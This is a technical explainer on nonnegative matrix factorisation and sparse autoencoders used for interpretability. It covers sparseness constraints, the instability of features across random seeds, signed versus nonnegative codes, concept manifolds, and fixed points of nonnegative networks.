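Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, ran NMF on two collections of face images. On the CBCL collection, which Lee and Seung had used, the learned features were the familiar noses and mouths. On the ORL collection, they were whole faces, confirming a result that Li and co-workers reported in 2001.

Li and co-workers attributed the difference mainly to the better alignment of the CBCL faces. This makes sense, because a fixed pattern cannot match a nose whose position changes between photographs. Image size doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Fu and colleagues found face parts with 49 patterns on 13,232 images of 101 by 101 pixels, almost 30 times as many pixels per image as in CBCL.

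Hoyer's remedy was to fix each pattern's score in advance on the 0-to-1 sparseness measure described earlier. For a nonnegative pattern $w$ with $n$ pixels, requiring sparseness $s$ is the same as requiring

$$\sum_i w_i=\bigl(\sqrt n-s(\sqrt n-1)\bigr)\lVert w\rVert.$$

A CBCL image has 361 pixels, so $s=0.8$ gives a ratio of sum to length of 4.6. A pattern with about 21 equally bright pixels and zeros elsewhere has that ratio. At $s=0.2$ the ratio is 15.4, which corresponds to about 237 equally bright pixels.

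The algorithm takes an ordinary step to lower the error, then moves each pattern to the nearest nonnegative vector with the required sum and length. To find that vector, it adds the same amount to every entry to correct the sum, then stretches the differences between entries until the length is right. It sets any negative entries to zero and repeats the process with the rest. The user can constrain the patterns, each unit's activations across the images, both or neither.

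On the ORL faces, Hoyer obtained local parts instead of whole faces by requiring sparser patterns. He showed results at sparseness levels of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 and found that the exact level mattered little. On the CBCL faces, lowering the sparseness of the patterns to 0.2 made them no longer local. When he left the patterns unconstrained and required a sparseness of 0.8 in the activations instead, NMF produced whole faces much like those of vector quantisation.

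The two-pixel example shows why requiring sparse activations can favour wholes. The pattern $(1,0)$ has a sparseness of 1 and the pattern $(2,1)$ has a sparseness of 0.18, so requiring sparse patterns selects the single pixels. Requiring sparse activations selects the whole images instead, because the first unit's activations on the two images are 1 and 0 when the dictionary consists of whole images, but 2 and 1 when it consists of single pixels.

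### Was it nonnegativity or sparsity?

In Hoyer's face experiments, everything was nonnegative, and whether parts appeared depended on the sparseness setting. NMF learned sparse patterns on CBCL without a sparseness constraint, with an average sparseness slightly below 0.8, but it did not on ORL. This suggests that nonnegativity produces parts when it produces a sparse dictionary, and that whether it does depends on the data.

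The result is partly circular, because the method requires each pattern to cover few pixels. It doesn't dictate which pixels, so the local face parts must still reflect regularities in the photographs. However, Hoyer judged the patterns by eye, and he didn't compare them with equally sparse patterns that allow negative values, which would settle whether nonnegativity is needed. He notes that his projection method would easily extend to signed vectors.

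Sparse activations don't always lead to wholes, either. Hoyer also used small patches of natural images, which he filtered and split into separate channels for positive and negative contrast. Plain NMF gave round blobs. Requiring a sparseness of 0.85 in the activations, with no sparseness constraint on the patterns, gave short oriented edges, which are much closer to the features that image-processing researchers consider useful. Sparse activations suit this kind of part because a single edge may be rare but cover many pixels, much as a rare disease may have many symptoms (Hoyer's example).

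### Sparse autoencoders from different random seeds

Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's activations lack the outermost of the three cones, because their dictionary entries may take either sign. As Donoho and Stodden point out, nonnegative codes alone never determine a dictionary, since any wider cone also contains the data. Even adding the single-pixel images to the two-pixel data would no longer determine the dictionary, because the patterns $(1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ also rebuild all four images with nonnegative codes. Only sparsity could then single out one dictionary.

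We can check whether sparsity is enough by training the same autoencoder from different random starting weights, or seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds.

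Each run used the same data in the same order. The comparison paired features from two runs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In an autoencoder with about 32,000 features trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42% of their features. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

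Unmatched features were less interpretable on average, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never find the first feature.

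How much the features agree across seeds depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose used mainly TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Older designs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations agreed more. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier reports of agreement came from these older designs, with smaller dictionaries.

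In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on one layer of GPT-2 with about 16,000 features. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In a TopK autoencoder with 64 active features per token, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. In a ReLU autoencoder with 62 active features, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK autoencoder. Both designs have nonnegative codes, so nonnegativity can't account for the difference in stability.

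### Why the runs disagree

Two runs can produce different features because training got stuck in different local optima, or because several dictionaries fit about equally well. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local optima. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for the second explanation, at least for some features. About 8% of their TopK autoencoder's features remained unstable even after training on up to 10 billion tokens. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they occupied nearly the same part of the activation space each time.

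Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data built from 100 known patterns in 32 dimensions. They drew 80 of the patterns freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of patterns in a plane can produce similar sums, much as the gap between the cones allowed for two pixels. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

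The unstable features also matter less. Removing stable features from the reconstruction did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. So the disagreement is a smaller problem for someone who wants to know what drives the model's predictions than for someone who wants a complete list of its features.

High interpretability scores don't rule out this problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but the features' automatic descriptions could still score well.

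Autoencoders can reconstruct almost equally well and still learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, BatchTopK on the language model Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features matched by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Even 29% may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be very unlikely among thousands of features.

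### Tying the dictionary to the data

Another response is to restrict the dictionary again, but in a way that suits signed data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every pattern to be a weighted average of the activations in the training data:

$$w_j=\sum_n c_{jn}x_n,\qquad c_{jn}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_n c_{jn}=1.$$

In practice they average over 32,000 representative points instead of the whole dataset, and a relaxed version lets each pattern deviate slightly from the average. They trained several methods on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model, with 2,000 patterns each. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched patterns over four runs with different seeds.

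| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| ReLU sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The archetypal autoencoder is as stable as the factorisation methods and reconstructs about as well as TopK, but the constraint may not be the only reason for its stability. In the published code, each pattern starts at one of the representative points. If the four runs used the same points, they started from the same dictionary, whereas the ordinary autoencoders started from different random ones.

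Stability also doesn't guarantee parts. In the two-pixel example, averages of $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ lie between those two points, so the only archetypal dictionary that rebuilds both images exactly consists of the images themselves. The archetypal constraint removes the ambiguity, but it also rules out the single pixels, which NMF could have found.

Fel and colleagues ran a test in which they knew the parts. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and passed them through vision models. Using exactly as many hidden units as objects, they checked whether any single unit indicated the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the archetypal autoencoder was right 95% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK and 83% for semi-NMF. If the objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the set, so TopK and semi-NMF did not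 do especially well. The archetypal autoencoder did much better, and better than one would expect from the two-pixel example, since no collage showed an object alone.

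## What can an additive representation not express?

Better data or a different training method can fix many of the failures described so far, but two limits remain whatever the data because they follow from the sign constraints. One applies to encoders with nonnegative weights and the other to nonnegative codes, and a network can have either limit without the other.

### Extra ink never lowers a unit

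Take a layer with nonnegative weights and an activation function that never decreases, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. Let $x'$ be an image with at least as much ink as $x$ at every pixel. Then

$$(Wx'+b)-(Wx+b)=W(x'-x)\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(Wx'+b)\ge\sigma(Wx+b).$$

In a layer with nonnegative weights and a nondecreasing activation function, raising an input never lowers any unit's activation. This property, called monotonicity, holds whatever the biases are, because they cancel when a unit's weighted sums for two inputs are compared. It also holds for every unit in a deep network of such layers, because raising the network's input never lowers the activations that one layer passes to the next. The theory of which inputs a nonnegative network returns unchanged also assumes monotonicity.

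So no unit can respond more strongly to $(1,0)$ than to $(1,1)$. A unit can respond to a ring, but it must respond at least as strongly to a filled disc of the same size, because the disc is the ring with more ink. The empty centre distinguishes the ring from the disc, but missing ink cannot increase a unit's activation. Similarly, a unit that responds to a 3 cannot become less active when added ink closes the two gaps and turns the 3 into an 8.

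A classifier can get around this by comparing its outputs. Let $r$ be the ink on the rim and $c$ the ink in the centre, and let the scores be $r$ for "ring" and $r+c-0.5$ for "disc". All the weights are nonnegative, yet "ring" wins when $c=0$ and "disc" wins when $c=1$. But the ring score doesn't depend on $c$, so someone who reads that unit alone could mistake a disc for a ring.

The limit does not apply to NMF codes either, because NMF has no encoder and fits all the activations together. With the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the "ring" image $(1,0)$ has the code $(1,0)$ and the "disc" image $(1,1)$ has the code $(0,1)$, so the first unit is active on the ring and inactive on the disc. But the second pattern covers the first, so by the rule given earlier the data can never uniquely determine this dictionary. The patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ also rebuild both images, and with them the first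 unit is active on both. The limit does apply to autoencoders with nonnegative encoder weights, such as Lemme and colleagues'.

### Detecting the empty centre

One remedy is to give the network a second copy of the image in which blank pixels have high values. The input then contains $x_i$ and $1-x_i$ for each pixel, so $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,1,0,0)$. A ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on the first and last entries and a bias of $-1$ has activation 1 on the first image and 0 on the second.

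The drawback is that the dictionary must also reconstruct blank paper. Each feature is now a pair of patterns, one for where ink should be and one for where it should not, instead of showing only what is present. Nothing built into the decoder keeps the two copies consistent, so it can make a pixel partly inked and fully blank at once.

Hoyer used a related arrangement, loosely modelled on the retina, with separate channels for positive and negative contrast. He illustrated each feature by drawing its weights in each channel, then a third picture of one channel minus the other. The difference picture is the easiest to read, but it reintroduces subtraction. No pixel in the data is positive in both channels, so the same is true of an exact reconstruction. An inexact reconstruction can make a pixel positive in both, and the difference picture would hide that conflict.

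Another remedy keeps the hidden weights nonnegative and lets the output weights have either sign. One hidden unit measures the rim, another measures the centre, and the output subtracts the second from the first. This suits a classifier, since each hidden unit still only accumulates evidence and cancellation happens only in the output layer. It suits an autoencoder less well, because a signed dictionary allows parts to subtract from one another.

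The soft penalties of Nguyen, Hosseini-Asl and their colleagues permit some subtraction anywhere. A unit can keep negative weights on the centre if detecting rings lowers the training loss enough. But a quadratic penalty is smaller when the same subtraction is spread over many small weights than when it is concentrated in a few large ones. At Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' setting of $\alpha=0.003$, a single weight of $-1$ adds 0.0015 to the loss, while weights of $-0.01$ on 100 centre pixels add only 0.000015 in total. A filled centre lowers the unit's input by 1 in both cases, but someone looking at a picture of the weights would probably miss the small ones.

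### Opposite ends of one concept

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models usually have signed encoder weights, so monotonicity does not restrict them. Their codes are nonnegative, however, so a unit can add its pattern but never subtract it.

Suppose a language model represents sentiment by adding $s\,d$ to its activations, where $d$ is a fixed direction and $s$ runs from $-1$ (hostile) to $1$ (friendly). A unit with the pattern $d$ can reconstruct the friendly end, but the hostile end is lost from the reconstruction unless another unit has the pattern $-d$. The autoencoder could instead use one unit with activation $s+1$ and a decoder bias of $-d$, as the units in the energy argument did. But that unit would have an activation of 1 on every neutral text, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code.

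Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that the constraint is unnecessary. They start from sparse coding, which looks for a code that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-(Dz+b)\rVert^2+\lambda R(z),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $R$ is a penalty that encourages zeros. A standard method alternates between a step that lowers the reconstruction error and a "proximal" step, which replaces the current values $u$ with

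$$\operatorname{prox}(u)=\arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert z-u\rVert^2+\lambda R(z).$$

One round from $z=0$ with step size 1 gives $\operatorname{prox}(D^{\top}x-D^{\top}b)$. If the matrix and bias inside the brackets are free parameters learned in training, this is an autoencoder's encoder with the proximal step as its activation function.

Different penalties then produce the familiar functions. Penalising the sum of the activations and forbidding negative ones gives a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$. Penalising the number of active units, with the same ban on negative values, gives JumpReLU. Keeping a value $u$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and dropping it adds $u^2/2$, so the function keeps positive values of at least $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Allowing at most $k$ active units, all nonnegative, gives TopK. In each case the ban on negative values is a constraint separate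 from sparsity. Removing it from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, with their signs. For $(3,-4,1)$ with $k=2$, TopK returns $(3,0,1)$ and AbsTopK returns $(3,-4,0)$.

Zhu and colleagues trained all three kinds on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, with 16 times as many units as input numbers. In one example, one AbsTopK unit was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The table shows their published scores averaged over the eight layers, and higher scores are better throughout.

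| Task | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology knowledge while keeping the rest | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Keeping one concept from being absorbed into another's unit | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Removing a misleading correlation, such as gender with profession | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Deleting one category's units without harming the others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Changing one fact about a thing but not its other facts | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
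| Classifying text from a few units | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

AbsTopK won 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied one and lost seven. Most of the margins are small, and Zhu and colleagues give no error ranges for them. The clearest gains are in the two deletion tasks. That makes sense for a concept like gender, because deleting one signed unit removes both ends of the concept, while a nonnegative code may need two deletions.

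They also steered models towards safer answers. On one layer of Qwen3 4B, steering raised the score on a safety test from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. A supervised method like the one in Shafran and colleagues' steering test reached 80.6 on that layer and did slightly better than AbsTopK on the other three layers tested.

None of this tests whether people can name the units. Zhu and colleagues left out the standard automatic labelling test because other researchers had questioned its reliability, so their claim of better interpretability is based on probing and steering.

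### Splitting a value in two

Supporters of nonnegative codes can reply that two one-sided units represent a signed value without loss, like the pairs of ReLU units in the energy argument. This extends to a whole autoencoder if we pair every AbsTopK unit with one that has the negated encoder and decoder weights, then apply ordinary TopK to the doubled list. In the example above, the doubled list is $(3,-4,1,-3,4,-1)$. Its two largest values, 3 and 4, correspond to the 3 and $-4$ that AbsTopK kept, so the reconstruction is identical.

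A TopK autoencoder twice as wide as an AbsTopK autoencoder can represent anything the AbsTopK one can. Zhu and colleagues compared the two at equal width, which gave AbsTopK twice as many usable directions. Their results show that signed activations help at a fixed width, but not that a nonnegative code with more units would do worse.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues did vary the width in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They began with the gated sparse autoencoder, a nonnegative design that computes whether a unit is active separately from how active it is, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the active values. In their version, a unit is zero when its input is within a band around zero, and can be positive or negative outside it.

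They first built synthetic data from 128 signed quantities, each present 5% of the time and positive in 70% of those cases. For the positive and negative ends of each quantity separately, they computed the factor that best rescaled the autoencoder's estimate to the true value, with 1 being ideal.

| Autoencoder | Units | Factor, positive end | Factor, negative end | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
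| Gated, nonnegative | 128 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.0130 |
| Gated, nonnegative | 256 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.0100 |
| Sign-aware | 128 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.0100 |

With one unit per quantity, the nonnegative code lost the negative values, which were rarer and usually smaller in magnitude than the positive ones, but with two units it kept both. So when data actually consist of signed quantities, the limit comes from having too few units, and doubling them removes it.

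The advantage was less consistent on real activations. Wieciech and colleagues compared autoencoders with an average of 64 active units per token on activations from three places in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At equal width, the sign-aware version explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more of the variance at the MLP outputs, 0.6 to 0.8 points less at the attention outputs, and about the same at the third place. With half as many units as the nonnegative version, it explained at most 0.8 points less, and sometimes more.

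That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because many units in the wider autoencoder were dead, or never active. At Pythia's MLP output, 74% of its 32,768 units were dead, leaving about 8,600, while almost all of the sign-aware autoencoder's 16,384 units were in use. The smaller dictionary therefore had nearly twice as many active units, and its advantage there may come from having fewer dead units rather than from saving one unit per opposite pair. Signs alone also don't guarantee a good reconstruction. At the same MLP output and at full width, AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance, the nonnegative gated autoencoder 71% and the sign-aware one 74%, although AbsTopK also used a different kind of encoder.

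### Do signed units have opposite meanings?

The argument for signed codes depends on the two sides of a unit being opposites that a person would recognise. Wieciech and colleagues tested this with a blinded audit of 150 sign-aware units that were active in both directions. Two language models read 12 passages from each side, described them, and then classified how the sides were related.

Of the 135 units with a consensus verdict, only two had sides that were coherent opposites. One of them separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plurals. The sides were unrelated in 64% of the units, close to the rates for randomly paired sides (65%) and AbsTopK units (59%). Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the units.

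The training objective explains why an autoencoder may store two unrelated features on opposite sides of one unit when units are scarce. If two features never occur together, representing both with the best shared direction loses a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of their average energy, where $c\le 0$ is the cosine similarity between them. This loss ranges from zero for exactly opposite features to half for perpendicular ones.

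So most signed units need two labels anyway, much as the ends of Murphy and colleagues' SVD entries did. This favours one-sided units, which need only one label each, but the audit doesn't prove they are easier to read. Wieciech and colleagues also matched nonnegative units whose patterns pointed in nearly opposite directions, and 63% of those pairs were unrelated too. The judges agreed only moderately, and both models are small.

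Signed units did better in steering. Pushing one in opposite directions usually changed the model's next-word predictions in opposite ways, with an average correlation of $-0.83$ between the two sets of changes. Random directions gave positive correlations of 0.35 to 0.49, because both pushes mostly disrupted the model. Using the near-opposite pairs of nonnegative units for the two pushes also gave positive correlations, from 0.38 to 0.71. A signed unit can therefore work as a two-way control even when neither end has a clear name. Two nonnegative units that point in roughly opposite directions are a poor substitute, although a pair with exactly opposite patterns would produce the same pushes as the signed unit.

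### Concepts that form curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values lie along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold, in a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl with hue running around it. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

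The sums that a nonnegative code can build fill only a cone. A signed code can describe every point on a circle centred on zero with two perpendicular patterns. With nonnegative activations, two patterns cover only a wedge, so (leaving the bias aside) the code needs at least three, for instance at 0°, 120° and 240°. The point at 60° then has the code $(1,1,0)$ and the point at 180° has the code $(0,1,1)$. Different stretches of the circle use different units, and no unit represents the whole circle. In $k$ dimensions, a nonnegative code needs at least $k+1$ patterns to cover every direction, while a signed code needs $k$.

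The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama used many more units to rebuild a shape than its dimension would suggest, rather than just one extra. Bhalla and colleagues define "capture" as a small, fixed group of units that rebuilds the whole shape, and "tiling" as many units that each cover a piece of it. In synthetic data with known shapes, a TopK autoencoder came closest to capture when it had about four active units. When allowed more, it spread each shape over redundant units. In Llama, some units for calendar years responded to years with the same last digit, while others responded to years in the same decade. Someone could label such a unit correctly and still not learn that the model arranges years along a curve.

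It is unclear how much of this comes from nonnegativity. All five kinds of autoencoder in the Llama experiment have nonnegative codes, so the experiment offers no comparison with signed codes. Sparsity alone would also encourage tiling. With the three patterns above, the activations for the point at 60° sum to 2, and adding a pattern at 60° cuts the sum to 1. In a signed code with patterns at 0° and 90°, the activations for that point sum to about 1.37, so the extra pattern would reduce the sum there too.

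Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts also help explain why autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different features. The three patterns would still cover the circle if rotated by any angle, and so would the two signed ones. The researchers' remedy is to look for groups of units that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, but the researchers consider it a workaround because units that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

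## Which inputs can a nonnegative autoencoder reproduce exactly?

The rule that extra ink never lowers a unit also limits which images a network can return unchanged. Such an image is a fixed point, an input $x$ with $T(x)=x$, where $T$ is the encoder followed by the decoder. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out when a nonnegative network has fixed points and where they lie. Under some conditions there is only one. Under other conditions, all the fixed points without black pixels are the same image at different brightnesses, though this may not hold for networks whose parts are strictly separate.

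### Two bars and a small leak

In another example with four-pixel images, the dictionary holds a bar across the top row, $(1,1,0,0)$, and a bar across the bottom row, $(0,0,1,1)$. Each encoder unit averages the two pixels of its own bar. The network uses ReLU activations and no biases. The image $(3,3,1,1)$ has the code $(3,1)$, which the decoder maps back to $(3,3,1,1)$. The network reproduces every image of the form $(a,a,b,b)$ exactly.

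Now let each encoder unit give 2% of its weight to the other bar. The code for the same image becomes

$$h_1=0.98\times 3+0.02\times 1=2.96,\qquad h_2=0.02\times 3+0.98\times 1=1.04,$$

and the output is $(2.96,\,2.96,\,1.04,\,1.04)$. The residual has a length of 0.08, which is 1.8% of the length of the image. Few people would notice the difference, but the set of exact images has shrunk a great deal. The top row comes back unchanged only if $0.98a+0.02b=a$, which means $a=b$. Only uniform grey images are now exact.

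If we feed the output back into the network, the rows move closer together again. Each pass multiplies the difference between them by $0.98-0.02=0.96$ and leaves their sum unchanged. After 17 passes, the difference has halved, and the image is approaching $(2,2,2,2)$, where every pixel equals the image's average. So a network can be very accurate on a single pass and still reproduce almost no images exactly.

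### Three properties of networks that only add

Write $x\le y$ if no pixel of $x$ is brighter than the same pixel of $y$, and $x\ll y$ if every pixel of $x$ is strictly darker. Monotonicity, described earlier, then means that $x\le y$ implies $T(x)\le T(y)$. For nonnegative images, Piotrowski and colleagues define two further properties:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{weakly scalable:}\quad & T(cx)\le c\,T(x)\ \text{ for every } c\ge 1,\\ \text{scalable:}\quad & T(cx)\ll c\,T(x)\ \text{ for every } c>1.\end{aligned}$$

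Doubling the brightness of the input at most doubles each output pixel of a weakly scalable network, and less than doubles each output pixel of a scalable one.

A monotonic layer with nonnegative weights and biases is also weakly scalable if its activation function is nonnegative and never gets steeper as its input grows from zero. This is because doubling $x$ doubles $Wx$ but not the bias. ReLU, tanh (a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1) and the sigmoid all meet these activation conditions. A stack of such layers is also monotonic and weakly scalable. The network is scalable as well if its output layer uses sigmoids, which give 0.5 for an input of zero, or if every output bias is positive and the output activation function is strictly increasing.

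The condition on the biases matters as much as the one on the weights. A ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of $-1$ outputs 0 for an input of 1 and 1 for an input of 2, so doubling the input more than doubles the output. Lemme and colleagues started their encoder biases at $-3$, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' soft penalty left some weights below zero. So the theorems that require weak scalability don't cover the networks that produced many of the pictures of parts described earlier.

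### When an exact image exists

Whether a fixed point exists depends largely on how the network treats very bright images. The asymptotic map describes this:

$$T_\infty(x)=\lim_{p\to\infty}\frac{1}{p}\,T(px).$$

In a network with only ReLUs, the biases become negligible as $p$ grows, and $T_\infty(x)$ is the product of the weight matrices times $x$. If every activation function in at least one layer flattens out, as tanh and the sigmoid do, $T_\infty(x)$ is zero. The spectral radius $\rho(T_\infty)$ is the largest $\lambda$ for which $T_\infty(x)=\lambda x$ has a nonzero nonnegative solution.

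A monotonic, weakly scalable network with a spectral radius below 1 has at least one fixed point. If we start with a black image and repeatedly feed the network's output back in, the images converge to a fixed point. Monotonicity ensures that no pixel gets darker at any step, and a spectral radius below 1 keeps the brightness from growing without bound. The limit is the darkest fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point is at least as bright in every pixel.

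With a radius above 1, no fixed point can have ink in every pixel, although the blank image may still be a fixed point. A radius of exactly 1 doesn't determine whether fixed points exist. Both two-bar networks have a radius of 1 and infinitely many fixed points, but if we add a bias of 0.1 to each output pixel, every pass increases the total ink and neither network has a fixed point.

Earlier results required a bound on the norms of the weight matrices, which limits how much one pass can lengthen an image. A bound on the radius is a weaker requirement because the radius measures growth over repeated passes. For example, suppose a network copies pixel 2 into pixel 1 at four times its brightness and ignores everything else. One pass can quadruple an image's length, but a second pass always returns a blank image, so the radius is 0.

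### When there is only one

If the network is scalable, it has a fixed point exactly when the radius is below 1, and that fixed point is unique and has ink in every pixel. The uniqueness takes a few lines to prove. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are different fixed points. Let $c$ be the largest ratio $v_i/u_i$ over all pixels, and label the two images so that $c>1$. Then $v\le cu$, and

$$v=T(v)\le T(cu)\ll c\,T(u)=cu.$$

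So $v$ is darker than $cu$ in every pixel. But the two are equal in the pixel with the largest ratio, which is a contradiction.

Piotrowski and colleagues also give a practical test for networks with nonnegative weights and biases and the activation functions above. If repeatedly passing a blank image through the network eventually makes every pixel positive, then the network again has a fixed point exactly when the radius is below 1, and that fixed point is unique.

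Even an autoencoder with separate parts may reproduce only one input exactly. If we multiply the decoder weights of the leak-free two-bar network by 0.9 and add a bias of 0.1 to each output pixel, its only fixed point is $(1,1,1,1)$. The input $(3,3,1,1)$ comes back as $(2.8,\,2.8,\,1,\,1)$.

### When the exact images lie on one ray

A network that is only monotonic and weakly scalable can reproduce many different images exactly, as the leak-free bars show. Piotrowski and colleagues give another example, the map $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1,\min\{2,x_2\})$, which leaves every point with $x_2\le 2$ unchanged. In both cases, some pixels do not influence others.

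Primitivity excludes these cases. It requires that, near a fixed point, brightening or dimming any pixel will, after enough passes, brighten or dim every pixel. A network is primitive at a fixed point if some power of its Jacobian there, the matrix of derivatives of each output pixel with respect to each input pixel, has only positive entries. Without the leak, the two-bar Jacobian has entries of 0.5 within each row of the image and 0 between rows, and the zeros remain in every power. With the leak, the entries are 0.49 and 0.01, so the Jacobian is already positive without taking higher powers.

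Suppose a network is monotonic and weakly scalable, maps strictly positive images (those with ink in every pixel) to strictly positive images, and is primitive at a strictly positive fixed point $u$. By the theorem, all its strictly positive fixed points lie on one ray. They have the form $\lambda u$, with $\lambda$ in an interval that may be a single point or extend to infinity. Repeated passes through the network from any strictly positive image converge to one of these fixed points.

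To see why, let $v$ be another strictly positive fixed point and let $\alpha$ be the smallest ratio $v_i/u_i$. Then $\alpha u\le v$, with equality in at least one pixel. If $\alpha\le 1$, weak scalability gives $T(\alpha u)\ge\alpha u$, so further passes can't lower any pixel of $\alpha u$. If $v$ were larger than $\alpha u$ in any pixel, primitivity would make it larger in every pixel after enough passes. But the passes don't change $v$, so $v$ would already have to be larger than $\alpha u$ everywhere, which contradicts the equality in at least one pixel. Hence $v=\alpha u$. If $\alpha>1$, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed, using the smallest multiple of $u$ that is at least $v$ in every pixel.

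The paper's abstract describes the fixed points of networks with nonnegative weights and biases as an interval without mentioning primitivity. The theorem does require primitivity, and the leak-free bars show that the condition is needed. The restriction to strictly positive images also matters, because almost every handwritten digit has a black background, where pixels are zero. If every weight in the network is positive and the activation functions are strictly increasing, a single nonzero input pixel makes every output pixel nonzero, so the network cannot exactly reproduce an image that has both zero and nonzero pixels.

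### Exact parts need pixels of their own

Unlike the bars, most parts overlap. For ReLU networks with nonnegative weights and biases, we can say exactly how much a dictionary's parts may overlap if the network is to reproduce every sum of them.

On nonnegative inputs, the ReLUs in such a network never replace anything with zero, so the network only multiplies by its weights and adds its biases. Let $W_e$ be the encoder matrix and $W_d$ the dictionary, with linearly independent patterns. The blank image is one of the sums, so the biases can't contribute anything to the output. Every code $h\ge 0$ must then satisfy $W_dW_eW_dh=W_dh$, which requires

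$$W_eW_d=I.$$

Each off-diagonal zero of the identity matrix $I$ is a sum of nonnegative terms, so every term must be zero. Encoder unit $j$ must therefore have zero weight on any pixel in another unit's pattern. But it must respond to its own pattern, so that pattern needs a pixel that is in no other pattern. This is the separability condition from the discussion of identifiable dictionaries.

The vertical and horizontal strokes meet this condition because each has a pixel that the other doesn't use. In the first four-pixel example, the encoder read those two pixels, at the top left and bottom right, and ignored the bottom-left pixel that the strokes share. The three-pixel patterns $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$ don't meet it because every pixel belongs to two of them. An encoder with negative weights can still recover their strengths, computing the first as $(x_1+x_2-x_3)/2$. Nonnegative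 encoder weights can therefore prevent exact reconstruction even when the data are perfect sums of parts. Pen strokes on real digits cross at many places, and few are likely to have a pixel that no other stroke uses.

### What happened on handwritten digits

Piotrowski and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST with 784 input pixels, 200 hidden units and 784 output pixels. They trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), clipping after each update to enforce the constraints. The losses in the table are mean squared errors per pixel on test images, averaged over ten training runs. An earlier version of their paper reported slightly different values that were not averaged. Swish is a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

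| Hidden and output activation functions | Weights | Biases | Test loss | Loss in earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, sigmoid | zero or more | zero or more | 0.2308 | 0.2308 |
| Tanh, tanh | zero or more | zero or more | 0.0063 | 0.0065 |
| Tanh, tanh | positive | zero or more | 0.0246 | 0.0255 |
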